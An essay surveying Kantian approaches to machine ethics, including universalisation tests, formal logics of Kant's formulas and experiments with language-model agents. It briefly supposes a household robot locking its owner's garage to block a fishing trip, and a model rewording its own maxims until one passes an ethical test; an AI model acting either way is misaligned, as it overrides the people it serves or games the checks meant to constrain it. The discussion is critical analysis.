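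In the third case, the surgeon would also fail the non-interference test if the patient had joined in the fraud to get a free operation. If every patient did that, insurers would start checking, so her reason for consenting would fail the generalisation test. Hooker and Kim count consent only when giving it is a coherent plan, so hers would not count.

### Choosing among the permitted actions

Kim and colleagues write the utility principle as a formula. The circumstances C(a) are the same for every option, so the version below leaves them out. An action plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) satisfies the principle only if

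◇∀A′(E(A′) → u(A) ≥ u(A′))

- A′ stands for any action that *a* might take.
- E(A′) means that A′ is available to *a* in these circumstances and passes the other two tests.
- u(A) is the total good that A can be expected to do for everyone it affects, minus the harm.

So *a* must be able to believe rationally that no permitted alternative would do more good. In some cities, for example, drivers push into a busy main road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, nobody expects it, and pushing in causes crashes. A rule that a car should push in can therefore pass in one city and fail in another, and a designer can find out which by asking local drivers.

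Hooker uses the Ford Pinto to show why the other tests come before weighing costs and benefits. In the 1970s Ford decided not to fix a fuel tank that could explode. The repair would have cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars, or $137.5 million, and prevented a projected 180 deaths. The managers concluded that this cost, about $764,000 per death prevented, exceeded the benefit. Hooker calls them conscientious but says they applied only one test. The managers could not deny that people would die, and drivers had not accepted the risk of a defect they didn't know about. Leaving the tanks alone therefore fails the non-interference test, which rules it out before the savings are considered.

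On this analysis, Ford could have avoided the wrong by telling people about the tank, provided they had other cars to choose from. Many people would say Ford still owed them the $11 repair.

The argument for the utility principle starts from the universality of reason. If I pursue happiness for its own sake, I must accept that anyone's happiness is worth pursuing. Hooker adds in a 2018 draft that I don't really value happiness unless I do what I can to promote it. This gives everyone's happiness some weight, but it doesn't show that I should maximise the total. Suppose a care robot can spend an hour giving one resident 10 points of benefit and another 2, or giving them 5 each. The first option has the higher total, but the second is better for whoever benefits less. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could favour the worst-off, as the philosopher John Rawls did, or combine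 the two aims, but they use the total to keep things simple.

McDonald objects that the principle demands too much. If I tell my car to take me to buy cheese, I don't want to hear that I could be doing something better for society. A designer can answer that a car that nagged its owner would annoy people and sell badly, and that an obedient one probably does more good.

The demand causes a more serious problem in the 2021 paper, where the non-interference principle protects a plan only if it also passes the utility principle. Suppose a man plans to spend Saturday fishing. His household robot can rationally believe that he would do more good at a food bank, so it is not constrained to believe that his plan is ethical. The non-interference principle then doesn't stop the robot from locking the garage, and only its own utility calculation might. Most ordinary pleasures would lose their protection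 this way. Kim and colleagues could solve the problem by protecting any plan that passes the other two tests, whether or not it does the most good.

### Weighing duties against one another

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson don't rule options out before comparing them. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties and that any of them may have to give way to another in a particular case. For the patient who refuses her medicine, their system considers three duties: not harming her, doing her good and respecting her autonomy. Hooker and Kim give the scores in that order:

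- Notify the supervisor: (0, 1, −2)
- Don't notify the supervisor: (0, −1, 2)

Neither option harms the patient. Notifying scores 1 for making her more comfortable and −2 for overriding her decision. If we add the scores, notifying totals −1 and keeping quiet totals 1.

Besides adding, the Andersons' system looks for a general rule that fits ethicists' verdicts on many such cases. The rule it found is that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision only if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm her or severely neglect her good. Under this rule, the robot should not challenge a patient who has made up her own mind and would lose only a little comfort.

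Hooker and Kim's principles lead to the opposite conclusion. Notifying the supervisor blocks none of the patient's plans in this version of the case, so both options pass the first two tests. Hooker and Kim assume that notifying does slightly more good, so under their utility principle the robot must notify. The patient's wish for secrecy could still affect how much good each option does. If the report would upset her more than the medicine would comfort her, the robot should keep quiet.

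Hooker and Kim's main objection to weighing autonomy against other people's gains is that enough small gains can outweigh anyone's autonomy. Suppose a company can please the media and raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends a manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule this out. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should matter so much more because more people stand to gain. A fixed score of −10,001 wouldn't help, because the gains of 10,002 shareholders would still outweigh it.

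This is a good objection to any system that adds up benefits person by person. It is weaker against the rule the Andersons' system found, because under that rule no amount of benefit justifies challenging a fully autonomous decision. False evidence also harms the manager, so it would violate the duty not to harm.

The Andersons wanted to avoid a fixed ranking of duties. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as ethical agents that rely neither on "imperfect" human behaviour nor on preloaded hierarchical laws. Hooker and Kim use a hierarchy with utility at the bottom, which protects the manager however many shareholders there are. But a system that weighs duties can always compare the options, even when each violates some duty, whereas Hooker and Kim's tests may rule out every option.

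### When every option fails

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) discusses a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. Five people are on the track ahead and one is on a side track, and you must choose a track. All six people have plans for the evening. You can't deny that staying on course will block five people's plans and that turning will block one person's, so both options fail the non-interference test. Yet about 90 per cent of people say they would turn.

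The utility principle doesn't prefer one death to five, because it compares an action only with permitted alternatives. Here there are none, so both options satisfy the formula because there is nothing to compare them with. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their braking example, which they say in their 2019 preprint "is not a trolley car dilemma" because braking need not cause a crash.

Hooker and Kim also hold that unethical behaviour isn't really action, because no coherent reasons explain it. But if you turn the trolley because fewer people will die, anyone can understand your reasons, and it would be strange to say that the brake failure meant you were no longer acting.

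Philosophers disagree about whether such situations are genuine dilemmas. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) argues against genuine dilemmas, which he defines as situations where an agent acts wrongly whatever she does, and so gives grounds for blame or guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Sophocles's Antigone, who ought to arrange her brother's burial and ought to obey the city's ruler, but can't do both. Guilt alone doesn't prove that a dilemma is genuine, since you might feel guilty about the death of the person on the side track even if turning was right.

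On the other side, *Moral dilemmas and the limits of ethical theory* argues that no ethical theory can avoid dilemmas and that an adequate one should admit them. This would be awkward for Hooker and Kim, who claim that wrongdoing involves contradicting oneself, because a mechanical failure shouldn't be able to force a careful driver into self-contradiction.

Hooker treats dilemmas as hard questions that have answers. In an essay promoting his book *Taking Ethics Seriously* (2018), he says we should agree on principles before considering particular issues, then keep to them even when we dislike the result. The book offers a solution even to the trolley problem, but the 2018 and 2021 formulas alone don't provide one.

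Kant thought that a collision of duties was inconceivable. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, also rules out such collisions. If O means "it is obligatory that", then Op → ¬O¬p, so nobody can have a duty to do something and also a duty not to do it. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* suggests treating this consistency as a requirement on lawmakers. A state can't justly enforce two legal duties that nobody can fulfil together, so it must revise them. This helps the designer of a driverless trolley, because the law can settle which track the trolley should take before its brakes fail.

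A simpler repair would be to use the utility principle to compare all the options whenever none of them passes. You would then turn the trolley, but you would also have to push a man off a footbridge into its path if that were the only way to save the five. About 90 per cent of people say they wouldn't push him. In the braking example, Kim and colleagues count *not* braking as a violation of the pedestrian's autonomy. By the same formula, not pushing the man violates the autonomy of the five. Pushing him fails too, so the choice falls to the utility principle, which favours pushing.

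Hooker and Kim therefore need a distinction between killing people and failing to save them. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* bases one on Kant's distinction between duties of justice, which a state may enforce, and duties of ethics, which it may not. The duty not to kill the man is a duty of justice, and the duty to help the five is a duty of ethics, so you may not push him. The driver's case is harder, because the driver kills somebody on either track. According to the paper, numbers alone don't settle it, since the person on the side track could complain of being wronged for the sake of the others.

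### Lock and Veer

McDonald describes two contracts that appear to satisfy every test but seem wrong.

In Lock, people who buy a self-driving car agree that it will stay locked unless they are doing whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. Everyone could agree to the same terms, and McDonald takes the arrangement to maximise utility. But a driver who can't get out of the car seems to have lost their autonomy, even though they consented.

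In Veer, everyone owns a self-driving car and accepts the same policy. When a crash seems inevitable, a car may save its occupants by swerving into one pedestrian, or into several if they are fewer than the occupants. McDonald again thinks that the policy passes every test and is wrong. He based the case on John Harris's "The Survival Lottery", in which a society kills people chosen by lot so that their organs can save several others.

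McDonald's remedy is Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating anyone, including oneself, merely as a means. Someone who makes a false promise to get a loan, for instance, treats the lender merely as a source of money. He argues that Lock's buyers treat their future selves as mere means to the general good, and that Veer's passengers treat pedestrians as mere means to their own survival.

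The remedy works well on the students' examination in the table, because the students use the patient's body to learn and she has no say. It also explains why you shouldn't push the man off the footbridge, since you need his body to stop the trolley.

It fits Veer less well. The passengers don't need the pedestrian for anything, and would be better off if the pavement were empty. They treat the pedestrian as an obstacle, not a means. McDonald could say that they still fail to treat the pedestrian as an end, which is the other half of Kant's formula. But he would then have to explain what treating someone as an end requires when somebody is bound to die.

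McDonald also needs to say what makes someone a *mere* means. I use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, and this is all right because the driver has agreed to take me. If agreement is always enough, Lock is all right too, because the buyer agreed. If it isn't, McDonald needs a further condition, which he leaves to ethical insight.

McDonald doubts that a machine could have such insight. The ability to recognise human beings perfectly would not enable software to identify persons in the moral sense, and philosophers disagree about what a person is. Some define a person by the ability to govern oneself by moral rules, others by having desires about one's own desires, and Peter Singer counts some animals as persons. McDonald was writing in 2022 about neural networks that classify objects. Today's language models can discuss these definitions at length, but somebody still has to decide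 which one they should apply.

### A reply on Hooker and Kim's behalf

Hooker and Kim don't make the following reply to McDonald, but their principles supply most of it.

Lock probably fails the utility principle. Someone stuck in a parked car does nobody any good, and would do more good by going shopping. The carmaker is permitted to sell the car without the lock, and doing so would do more good.

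The buyer's consent is also doubtful. Hooker and Kim require that giving consent be a coherent plan. Most people buy a car to go where they like, but under these terms the car will hardly ever let them out when they arrive, so the contract defeats their reason for signing it. A devoted utilitarian might sign for a different reason, but could later change their mind. If binding consent requires a way of ending the arrangement, as it must to rule out slavery, the car has to let its owner out.

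Veer is harder to dismiss. As McDonald words it, the policy seems to let a car with one occupant kill one pedestrian, which saves no lives overall and so has no clear advantage in utility. Suppose instead that cars swerve only when this saves lives, and that each year 100 cars, each with three occupants, can avoid a fatal crash only by hitting and killing one pedestrian. If the cars never swerve, 300 people die. If they always swerve, 100 die. Someone who spends as much time at risk in cars as on foot has an excellent reason to accept this policy.

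Hooker and Kim can say that no real society could adopt the policy with everyone's consent, because children can't consent and adults have no realistic alternative to walking near roads. But McDonald asks us to imagine that everyone has agreed. If the agreement were free and informed, Hooker and Kim would have to accept the policy, and I don't find that absurd. The policy would be much less attractive to someone who walked everywhere and hardly ever used a car, since they would bear more of the risk and get less of the protection.

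So the reply deals with Lock and weakens Veer as a counterexample. It does not help with the students' examination, where there is no contract to find fault with.

### Five tables for one dinner

Suppose you ask a booking agent to find a table for dinner at eight. It reserves a table at each of five restaurants so that you can choose later, then cancels four of the reservations at six. Cancelling is free, and the town has 20 restaurants with 20 tables each, or 400 in all.

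The plan fails the generalisation test. On Saturday, 300 parties want to eat out. If the agent's reasons are that you would like a choice and that holding tables costs you nothing, they apply to nearly everybody. If all 300 parties tried to reserve five tables each, the first 80 would take all 400 tables. The other 220 would find nothing until six, and the restaurants would soon start charging deposits.

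The verdict changes if the agent has a more specific reason. For example, you may be waiting to hear whether a guest uses a wheelchair, and only some of the restaurants have step-free entrances. If 15 parties are in this position, they reserve 75 tables and the other 285 parties reserve one each. The total is 360 tables, so the plan can pass. But if the agent would also have reserved five tables for someone who couldn't decide between Thai and Italian, the wheelchair was not its real reason, and the general plan is the one to test.

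The result also depends on how many parties eat out. If only 40 do so on a quiet Tuesday and each reserves five tables, they take 200 of the 400, so the general plan passes unless the restaurants object to 160 cancellations.

The result of the non-interference test depends partly on what the agent can see. The agent can rationally believe that it isn't stopping anyone from eating at the Thai restaurant if the website shows plenty of free tables, but not if it takes the last table while other people are on a waiting list. However, someone who takes the last table and eats at it blocks the same people, so the test gives the same result whether a diner uses the table or only holds it. This is still true if we say, as with the last slice of brie, that the people waiting planned to eat there only if a table was free, because then neither booking interferes with their plans.

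The agent's designer has less room for doubt, because with 100,000 users some restaurants are sure to be left with empty tables they had planned to fill. The restaurants agreed to free cancellation, but probably for guests whose plans change, not for guests who expect from the start to cancel four bookings out of five. If the agent marked its bookings as provisional, each restaurant could accept them, charge for them or turn them down. Even then, the other diners whom the restaurants turn away would not have agreed to anything.

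If the plan has passed so far, the agent uses the utility principle to compare it with reserving one table. Suppose having a choice is worth 2 points to you, and a restaurant loses 5 points when it loses a table's custom. If each cancelled table has a one-in-four chance on Saturday of standing empty when someone would otherwise have used it, the four cancellations lose the restaurants 5 points in total on average. That is more than the 2 points you gain, so the agent should reserve one table. On Tuesday those tables would have stood empty anyway, so the restaurants lose nothing, and the principle *requires* the agent to reserve five.

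Suppose that one restaurant is popular even on Tuesdays. Twenty parties include it among their five bookings, which takes all its tables. A family phones at noon to book a table for a birthday, and the restaurant turns them away. If the 20 parties choose evenly among their five restaurants, only about four will eat there. The other tables, about 16, come free at six, but by then the family has made other plans. The restaurant agreed to provisional bookings and doesn't mind, because walk-in customers fill the tables.

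Holding five tables each can pass every test. There are enough tables in town for everyone to hold five, the family planned to come only if there was a table, and the 20 parties gain 40 points from having a choice while the family loses perhaps 10. But the family can reasonably complain that each party took five tables to use one, while the family couldn't get the one it wanted. The tests lack a principle about fair shares, such as that nobody may hold more of something scarce than they will use while others are waiting for it.

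Rawls's concern for the worst-off, which Kim and colleagues mention as an alternative to maximising the total, would favour the family here. But it depends on how well off people end up, not on who took too much. If the family had been just as happy at the pizzeria next door, they would have no grounds for complaint under this principle, although each of the 20 parties would still have held five tables to use one.

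## Building the tests into machines, and experiments with them

A designer who wants a machine to satisfy these tests needs software that can apply them. Kim and colleagues outlined a design in 2021, and Hooker restated it in the 2024 position paper in Nerode and Liu's volume. Neither paper reports a working system. Other researchers have built or specified parts of one, mostly logics for checking a rule that someone has already written. A few have run experiments on whether asking "what if everyone did that?" changes what people and language models do.

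### From a rule to a test proposition

The design separates the machine that acts from the program that judges its rules. For an ambulance, it would work like this:

1. The designer writes the ambulance's instructions as production rules, if-then rules of the kind that Allen Newell used in his work on human thinking. One might be: if the siren would shorten the journey, use it.
2. A separate program, which Hooker calls a metasystem, substitutes the rule into a principle. For generalisation, it replaces C with "the siren would shorten the journey" and A with "use the siren". The result is a test proposition: one can rationally believe that sirens could still shorten journeys if every ambulance used them in this way.
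3. Machine learning estimates whether the test proposition is true, from evidence such as drivers' answers to a survey.
4. If the proposition is false, the rule is unethical and the designer has to change it.
5. The ambulance runs on the rules that pass. The test propositions stay outside its rule base.

Substitution is easy to automate for generalisation, because the program only has to copy the two halves of the rule into a formula. For non-interference, substitution needs a separate test proposition for each plan that the rule might block, so somebody has to list the plans. For utility, it needs every alternative that passes the other tests, which Kim and colleagues admit is harder to automate.

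Hooker adds that the metasystem could collect the test propositions and check them for logical consistency. This might catch a firm that assumed a street was quiet to pass one test and busy to pass another.

Estimating whether a test proposition is true is hard because the evidence comes from a world where most people don't follow the rule. Suppose drivers in the towns surveyed hear up to five sirens a day, and 95 per cent of them give way. If every ambulance used its siren whenever it would help, drivers might hear 40 a day. The data include no town like that, so a model trained on them would have to extrapolate, and drivers asked what they would do could only guess. Better evidence might come from how people respond to a noise they already hear too often, such as car alarms.

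The design also requires the part of the machine that makes ethically relevant decisions to run on rules. Kim and colleagues defended this in 2021 by noting that an ordinary car already depends on more than 100,000 lines of code, and that some driverless-car companies had returned to hand-written rules. The most capable agents of 2026 are neural networks, for which Kim and colleagues suggest extracting rules that approximate the network's behaviour and testing those rules. But if the extracted rules match the network on 99 per cent of 100,000 journeys, the tests don't cover what it does on the other 1,000, which may include the strangest and most dangerous ones.

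### Rules with exceptions

Everyday reasoning is what logicians call non-monotonic, which means that learning something new can make you withdraw a conclusion. If a friend promises to repay a loan, you conclude that you will get your money back, but you withdraw that conclusion when you hear that the friend is bankrupt. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from what you already accept still follows whatever else you learn.

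Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, described three ways a machine might apply Kant's imperative. It could check maxims for simple consistency and deduce actions from facts. It could use commonsense practical reasoning, which is non-monotonic. Or it could deliberate much as people revise their beliefs, looking for a coherent whole. *Deontological Machine Ethics* points out that the first approach may achieve very little, because a bare consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

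Kant added further principles to draw more conclusions from the test, and these principles have exceptions. In Powers's example, as McDonald summarises it, Kant's argument against suicide relies on the claim that self-love exists to further life. Even Kant might have allowed people to give up their lives to save those they love, so the principle holds in general but not always. Powers doubted that such principles could be put in a form that a machine could compute with.

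Hooker replies that exceptions belong in the agent's stated reasons. For example, if an ambulance should use its siren in an emergency unless the noise would endanger the patient, the designer can write "there is an emergency and the noise won't endanger the patient" into C, and ordinary logic is then enough. He adds that non-monotonic logic describes a process of reasoning, whereas a test proposition only has to state the outcome.

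This works for exceptions that a designer can list. But the reasons in an action plan must be jointly sufficient, and nobody can list every reason to keep a siren off, such as a parade of nervous horses. Programmers usually deal with this by writing a default rule to use the siren unless there is evidence of a reason not to. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright recommends answer set programming for driverless cars. It is an efficient way to program non-monotonic reasoning, in which a rule can apply simply because the program has failed to find an exception.

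Hooker could accept such defaults for use on the road and still test them offline with ordinary logic. The metasystem would need a rough estimate of how often the exceptions arise, which could come from the ambulances' logs.

His reply doesn't directly address Powers's example, where the exceptions are to a general claim about the world and not to the agent's own rule. But his design can handle those exceptions too. Machine learning estimates how often something happens, so it can still predict that sirens save time even if a few drivers ignore them. A system that relies on strict proofs can't allow for such exceptions.

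### A program for Kant's second formula

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) present a program that checks whether an action violates the principle that no one should be treated merely as a means. McDonald wanted machines to follow this principle but doubted they could apply it. The program is part of HERA, a free Python library of ethical principles.

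The user describes a situation by listing the possible actions, their consequences, the goals of each action, the people involved, and whether each action or consequence affects each person for better or worse. The user also states what causes what. The program treats one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. It then applies these definitions:

- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none of its goals harms them.
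- An action treats a person as a means if they are affected by the action itself, or by one of its consequences, and whatever affects them helps to bring about a goal.
- An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

The table gives the program's verdicts on Lindner and Bentzen's main cases.

| Case | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is in pain and kills himself. | Forbidden | His goal is his death, which can't benefit him. |
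| Bob has a leg amputated to save his life. | Permitted | The operation harms him, but his survival benefits him. |
| Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will enjoy seeing her happy. | Forbidden | Alice's happiness is a means and not a goal. |
| Bob does the same, but also wants Alice to be happy. | Permitted | Alice's happiness is now a goal too. |
| Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it. | Forbidden | His goal harms her. |
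| Bob lets Alice drown. | Permitted | He doesn't use her for anything. |

The verdicts on suicide and the false promise agree with Kant's, but the verdict on the drowning does not. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue Alice. However, the principle depends only on how many people benefit, not on how much each of them gains. If Bob could either rescue Alice or buy ice creams for two children, he would have to buy the ice creams.

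Kant also thought it wrong to waste one's talents. Lindner and Bentzen say their system can't represent this case, because being lazy and becoming an artist both benefit Bob.

Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader definition of a means, which covers anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action, even if the effect doesn't help to achieve the goal. The choice of definition matters in the trolley problem, where turning the trolley saves five people but kills one on the side track. That person's death does nothing to save the five, so under the narrower definition the person is not a means and you may turn the trolley. Under the broader one, the person is a means and not an end, so you may not. The user chooses which definition to apply.

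The model of the false promise leaves out the promise and includes only that Bob takes $100, that he means to keep it, and that this is bad for Alice. If Bob won the money from Alice at poker, the user could enter the same description, and the program would forbid the action even though she had agreed to play. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge how demanding the principle is. It requires you to include a taxi driver's earnings among your goals when you take a taxi, and an attacker's interests when you defend yourself.

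The program shows that a machine can apply Kant's second formula once someone has described the situation. But its verdict depends a good deal on that description. If the user had entered Bob's goal as "free of pain" and counted this as good for him, the program would have permitted the suicide. Applying the formula still requires the insight that McDonald thought machines lacked, and here the user supplies it.

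### Proving that lying is wrong

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) used Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof and can find many proofs by itself. Singh started from an existing version of deontic logic in Isabelle and added about 100 lines, including Kant's first formula, the Formula of Universal Law, as an axiom.

In Singh's system, a maxim (C, A, G) means doing act A in circumstances C for goal G. The axiom prohibits a maxim if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. This is Korsgaard's practical reading, and G represents the agent's purpose, which Hooker and Kim's formula has no term for. Helping the poor fails their formula but passes Singh's test, because the helper's goal is achieved when nobody is poor.

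Singh also found that the axiom leads to a contradiction unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Kantian philosophers had not discussed this restriction.

The system gives three main results:

- **Lying is prohibited.** The liar's goal requires somebody to believe a falsehood. Singh assumes that if everyone told this falsehood, nobody would believe it, so the liar couldn't achieve the goal.
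- **Joking is permitted.** A joker also says something false, but nobody has to believe it for the joke to work.
- **Lying to a murderer at the door is permitted.** Singh follows Korsgaard, who argues that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so that you are lying to a liar.

The last result is less secure than it looks, because the program permits the lie only in the sense that nothing in it forbids the lie. The proof leaves out the assumption that condemned ordinary lying. If everyone told murderers that the victim was out, and murderers therefore stopped believing it, the lie would no longer protect anyone and would seem to fail the test. According to a comment in the code, the proof also doesn't use the assumptions about what the murderer believes, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

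Korsgaard's argument also doesn't cover a murderer who announces his intentions. She thinks you should refuse to answer him. But refusing to answer might have given Anne Frank's family away. Hooker's defence of their helpers' lie works even though the police didn't hide what they wanted.

Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a system behaves as Kantian ethics should. They check, among other things, whether the system's obligations ever contradict one another and whether it can prohibit both conventional acts, such as false promises, and natural ones, such as killing. Singh's system passed all eight. A version of Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and the underlying logic alone passed none. Singh chose the tests and checked the system against them while developing it, so the perfect score mainly shows that the system does what Singh intended.

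Like Lindner and Bentzen, Singh has to describe each case by hand. A complete "ethics engine" would also need one program to turn a real situation into a maxim and another to turn the verdict into an instruction. Singh built only the part in between. The first program's task would be harder. Singh gives the example of a man called John Doe, whose maxim includes having that name among the circumstances in which he will lie for money. The maxim passes the test because very few people share the name. Singh regards this as a limitation, and Hooker and Kim's generality requirement would remove it if somebody could establish whether he would also lie under another name.

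### A newer logic, and an old problem with promises

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, deals with made-up circumstances by leaving circumstances out of maxims. A maxim has only an action and a purpose, such as "I will make a false promise to Jan to get money to travel". The logic then replaces names with variables, so the universal law becomes "everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody".

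To test a maxim, we suppose that Karli wills the universal law and also wills her own maxim in the same world, then look for a contradiction. Under one rule of the logic, anyone who acts for a purpose must take the action to be a cause of it. If everyone makes false promises, nobody believes them, and Karli's promise doesn't cause her to get the money. She is therefore committed to the contradiction that her promise does and does not cause her to get the money.

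Olson proves on paper that it is wrong to make a false promise, to murder a rival for a job, or to never help anybody. Hooker and Kim's formula permits indifference, but Olson rules it out by adding that a person must be alive to will anything. Everyone needs somebody's help to stay alive, if only as a baby, so Karli could will nothing in a world where nobody helps.

The same rule might also cover murder for revenge, where Korsgaard found it hard to see a contradiction. If everyone killed the people they wanted revenge on, and someone wanted revenge on Karli, she would be dead.

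But the maxim Olson tests is extreme. A weaker one, "I will never help strangers, so that I have time for leisure", would pass the test because parents could still keep their babies alive. The duty Olson derives is also peculiar, because the formula, read literally, obliges Karli to help somebody *in order to have leisure time*. If the machine were also given the fact that helping people gave her no leisure, it would have to both require and forbid this maxim.

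Powers's worry about exceptions also applies to the proof about promises. Olson assumes that people believe a promise to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones. In the real world, people make false promises every day and lenders still lend. If a programmer added one real false promise to the machine's facts, the logic would imply that nobody believes any promise. Then even an honest borrower's promise could not be a cause of getting the money, so the logic would forbid honest borrowing too.

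Olson acknowledges that the practice of promising survives occasional broken promises, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". Until then, the proof doesn't distinguish a world with some liars from one where everyone lies, and the argument about false promises depends on that distinction.

### Asking a language model

McDonald raised a more basic objection in 2022. To apply the generalisation principle, a machine has to imagine a world where everyone acts on the same plan. He thought this went far beyond the pattern recognition neural networks were good at, and might require very significant advances in AI.

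This objection was reasonable for the networks he had in mind, which did things like recognise objects, but it is no longer a good one. By 2024 anyone could ask a chatbot to describe such a world, and the models of 2025 and 2026 can also write and run a simulation of one. The harder questions now are whether the model predicts that world correctly and whether it is testing the right plan.

Sanwoolu (2025) proposes letting language models form and test maxims. Sanwoolu argues that AI systems can't be moral agents in Kant's sense but can still follow his procedure, much as a child can be honest before understanding why honesty matters.

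Forming a maxim is the harder part, because it means noticing which facts matter. Suppose I have promised Toby $5,000. My first maxim is to keep my promises. If Toby extracted the promise by threatening me, I should notice this and revise the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress. Kant used "judgement" to mean the ability to connect general rules with particular cases. Sanwoolu thinks the attention mechanism in language models, which relates each word to the others around it, can also make this connection. For example, it lets a model give "lies" different meanings in "speak no lies" and "he lies down".

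The analogy is quite weak, because a model might be perfect at working out what a word means in a sentence but bad at working out which facts are morally relevant. Sanwoolu also gives an example, which is more informative.

Sanwoolu told Google's model Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it for Harry's maxim and whether it could be universalised. Gemini suggested that Harry would use an inefficient oven even though it wasted energy. It concluded that this was unethical, because resources would run out if everyone did the same. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini offered three:

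- Harry will use whatever appliances he has, however inefficient. Gemini thought this would probably fail.
- He will use this oven because he can't afford a better one. Gemini thought this might pass or fail.
- He will use it this once and work towards something more sustainable. Gemini thought this would probably pass.

Sanwoolu credits Gemini's answer with mentioning that Harry might be poor, but objects that it evaluates the maxims by their consequences. Gemini's argument is closer to Marcus Singer's than to Kant's. Hooker and Kim's test is whether Harry's reasons would still hold if everyone with an old oven did the same. If he used the oven because it was the one he had and he wanted bread, they probably would, so the test would allow him to bake.

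The prompt also did not include Harry's reasons, so Gemini had to invent them. That does little harm when a model is discussing Harry, but it is more worrying when a model judges its own plans, because it could keep rewording a maxim until one passed. The generality requirement would rule out the common excuse "just this once" if the model would make the same exception next week. Engineers could check this by running the model on next week's case, but, as with any stated reason, they would also need evidence that the model acted on the maxim.

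Sanwoolu suggests training a model by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour. The model would watch a Kantian agent and learn to act like one. Nobody has tried this. As Kant pointed out, an honest shopkeeper and one who only wants a good reputation may charge the same prices. A machine that saw only the prices couldn't learn which maxim each was following. Choosing the Kantian agent would also require the principle that the machine is supposed to learn.

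### Experiments on universalisation

People seem to use something like the generalisation test without any training in philosophy. In the 2020 paper *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues told participants about a lake where one person starts using a new kind of hook that catches more fish. A few people can use the hook harmlessly, but if many do, the fish will die out. Participants judged the person's action less acceptable when many others wanted to use the hook than when few did, even though the person did no harm in either case. Children showed a similar pattern.

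This matches an important detail of Hooker and Kim's principle, which concerns only people with the same reasons. Hardly anyone has the reason to use the hook if few people want it. But the participants were told that the fish would die, so they may have considered bad results, as Singer does, rather than whether the fisherman's reasons would still hold.

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to one another. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each catches 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, and the same catch would empty the lake the next month.

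Most of the models fished until the lake's stock collapsed, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The resource lasted significantly longer when the researchers added a sentence to the agents' instructions saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink.

The sentence prompts each agent to think about what would happen if everyone did the same, but it also gives the safe catch. That number would help an agent that had simply failed to work it out, whether or not the agent cared about universal laws. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some agents only the total safe catch and others only the question "what if everyone did this?"

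A 2025 replication by Pedro Curvo and colleagues suggests that the arithmetic matters. Large models sustained the resource with or without the added sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. If the larger models could already work out the consequences of overfishing, the sentence gave them no new information.

Other researchers have trained the models instead of instructing them. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, also from 2024, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. One version rewarded the model for the two players' combined score. Another, which the researchers call deontological, penalised it for betraying a player who had cooperated in the previous round.

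The model learned to follow these rewards, and this kind of training could also undo selfish behaviour it had learned earlier. Some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. But the deontological reward teaches one rule, not to betray those who cooperate. The researchers chose that rule, and the model never had to test it. A company could train a model to follow the generalisation principle this way only if it could score each plan correctly, and it would again face the problem of predicting a world where everyone adopts the plan.

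Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude takes a looser approach. It describes ideals related to universalisation as helpful, including the golden rule, the veil of ignorance, and asking what policies one would want a broader class of agents to follow in a similar situation. It doesn't make universalisation a test that every action must pass.

It also recommends a more practical exercise, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send the same message and chooses the best policy for responding to them all, since it usually can't tell who is writing to it. If 10,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, nearly all of them want to avoid an accident, so answering is the better policy even if one or two have worse motives.

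This puts the model in the designer's position, because it chooses a rule for many people at once. But it chooses the rule with the best balance of benefit and harm. Hooker and Kim would allow that comparison only after a rule had passed their other tests. Joint autonomy might rule out an answer that was certain to help somebody injure another person, however many accidents it prevented.

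## Whether an agent that passes the tests is ethical or safe

Checking a machine's rules is worth the trouble only if machines that pass the checks behave better. Hooker and Kim promise a great deal here. In their 2019 article they argue that a truly autonomous machine, meaning one that acts on reasons of its own, cannot act unethically. The argument has four steps:

1. An action is behaviour that the agent's reasons can explain.
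2. Reasons can explain behaviour only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Behaviour that breaks an ethical principle is therefore not an action, so autonomous actions cannot be unethical.

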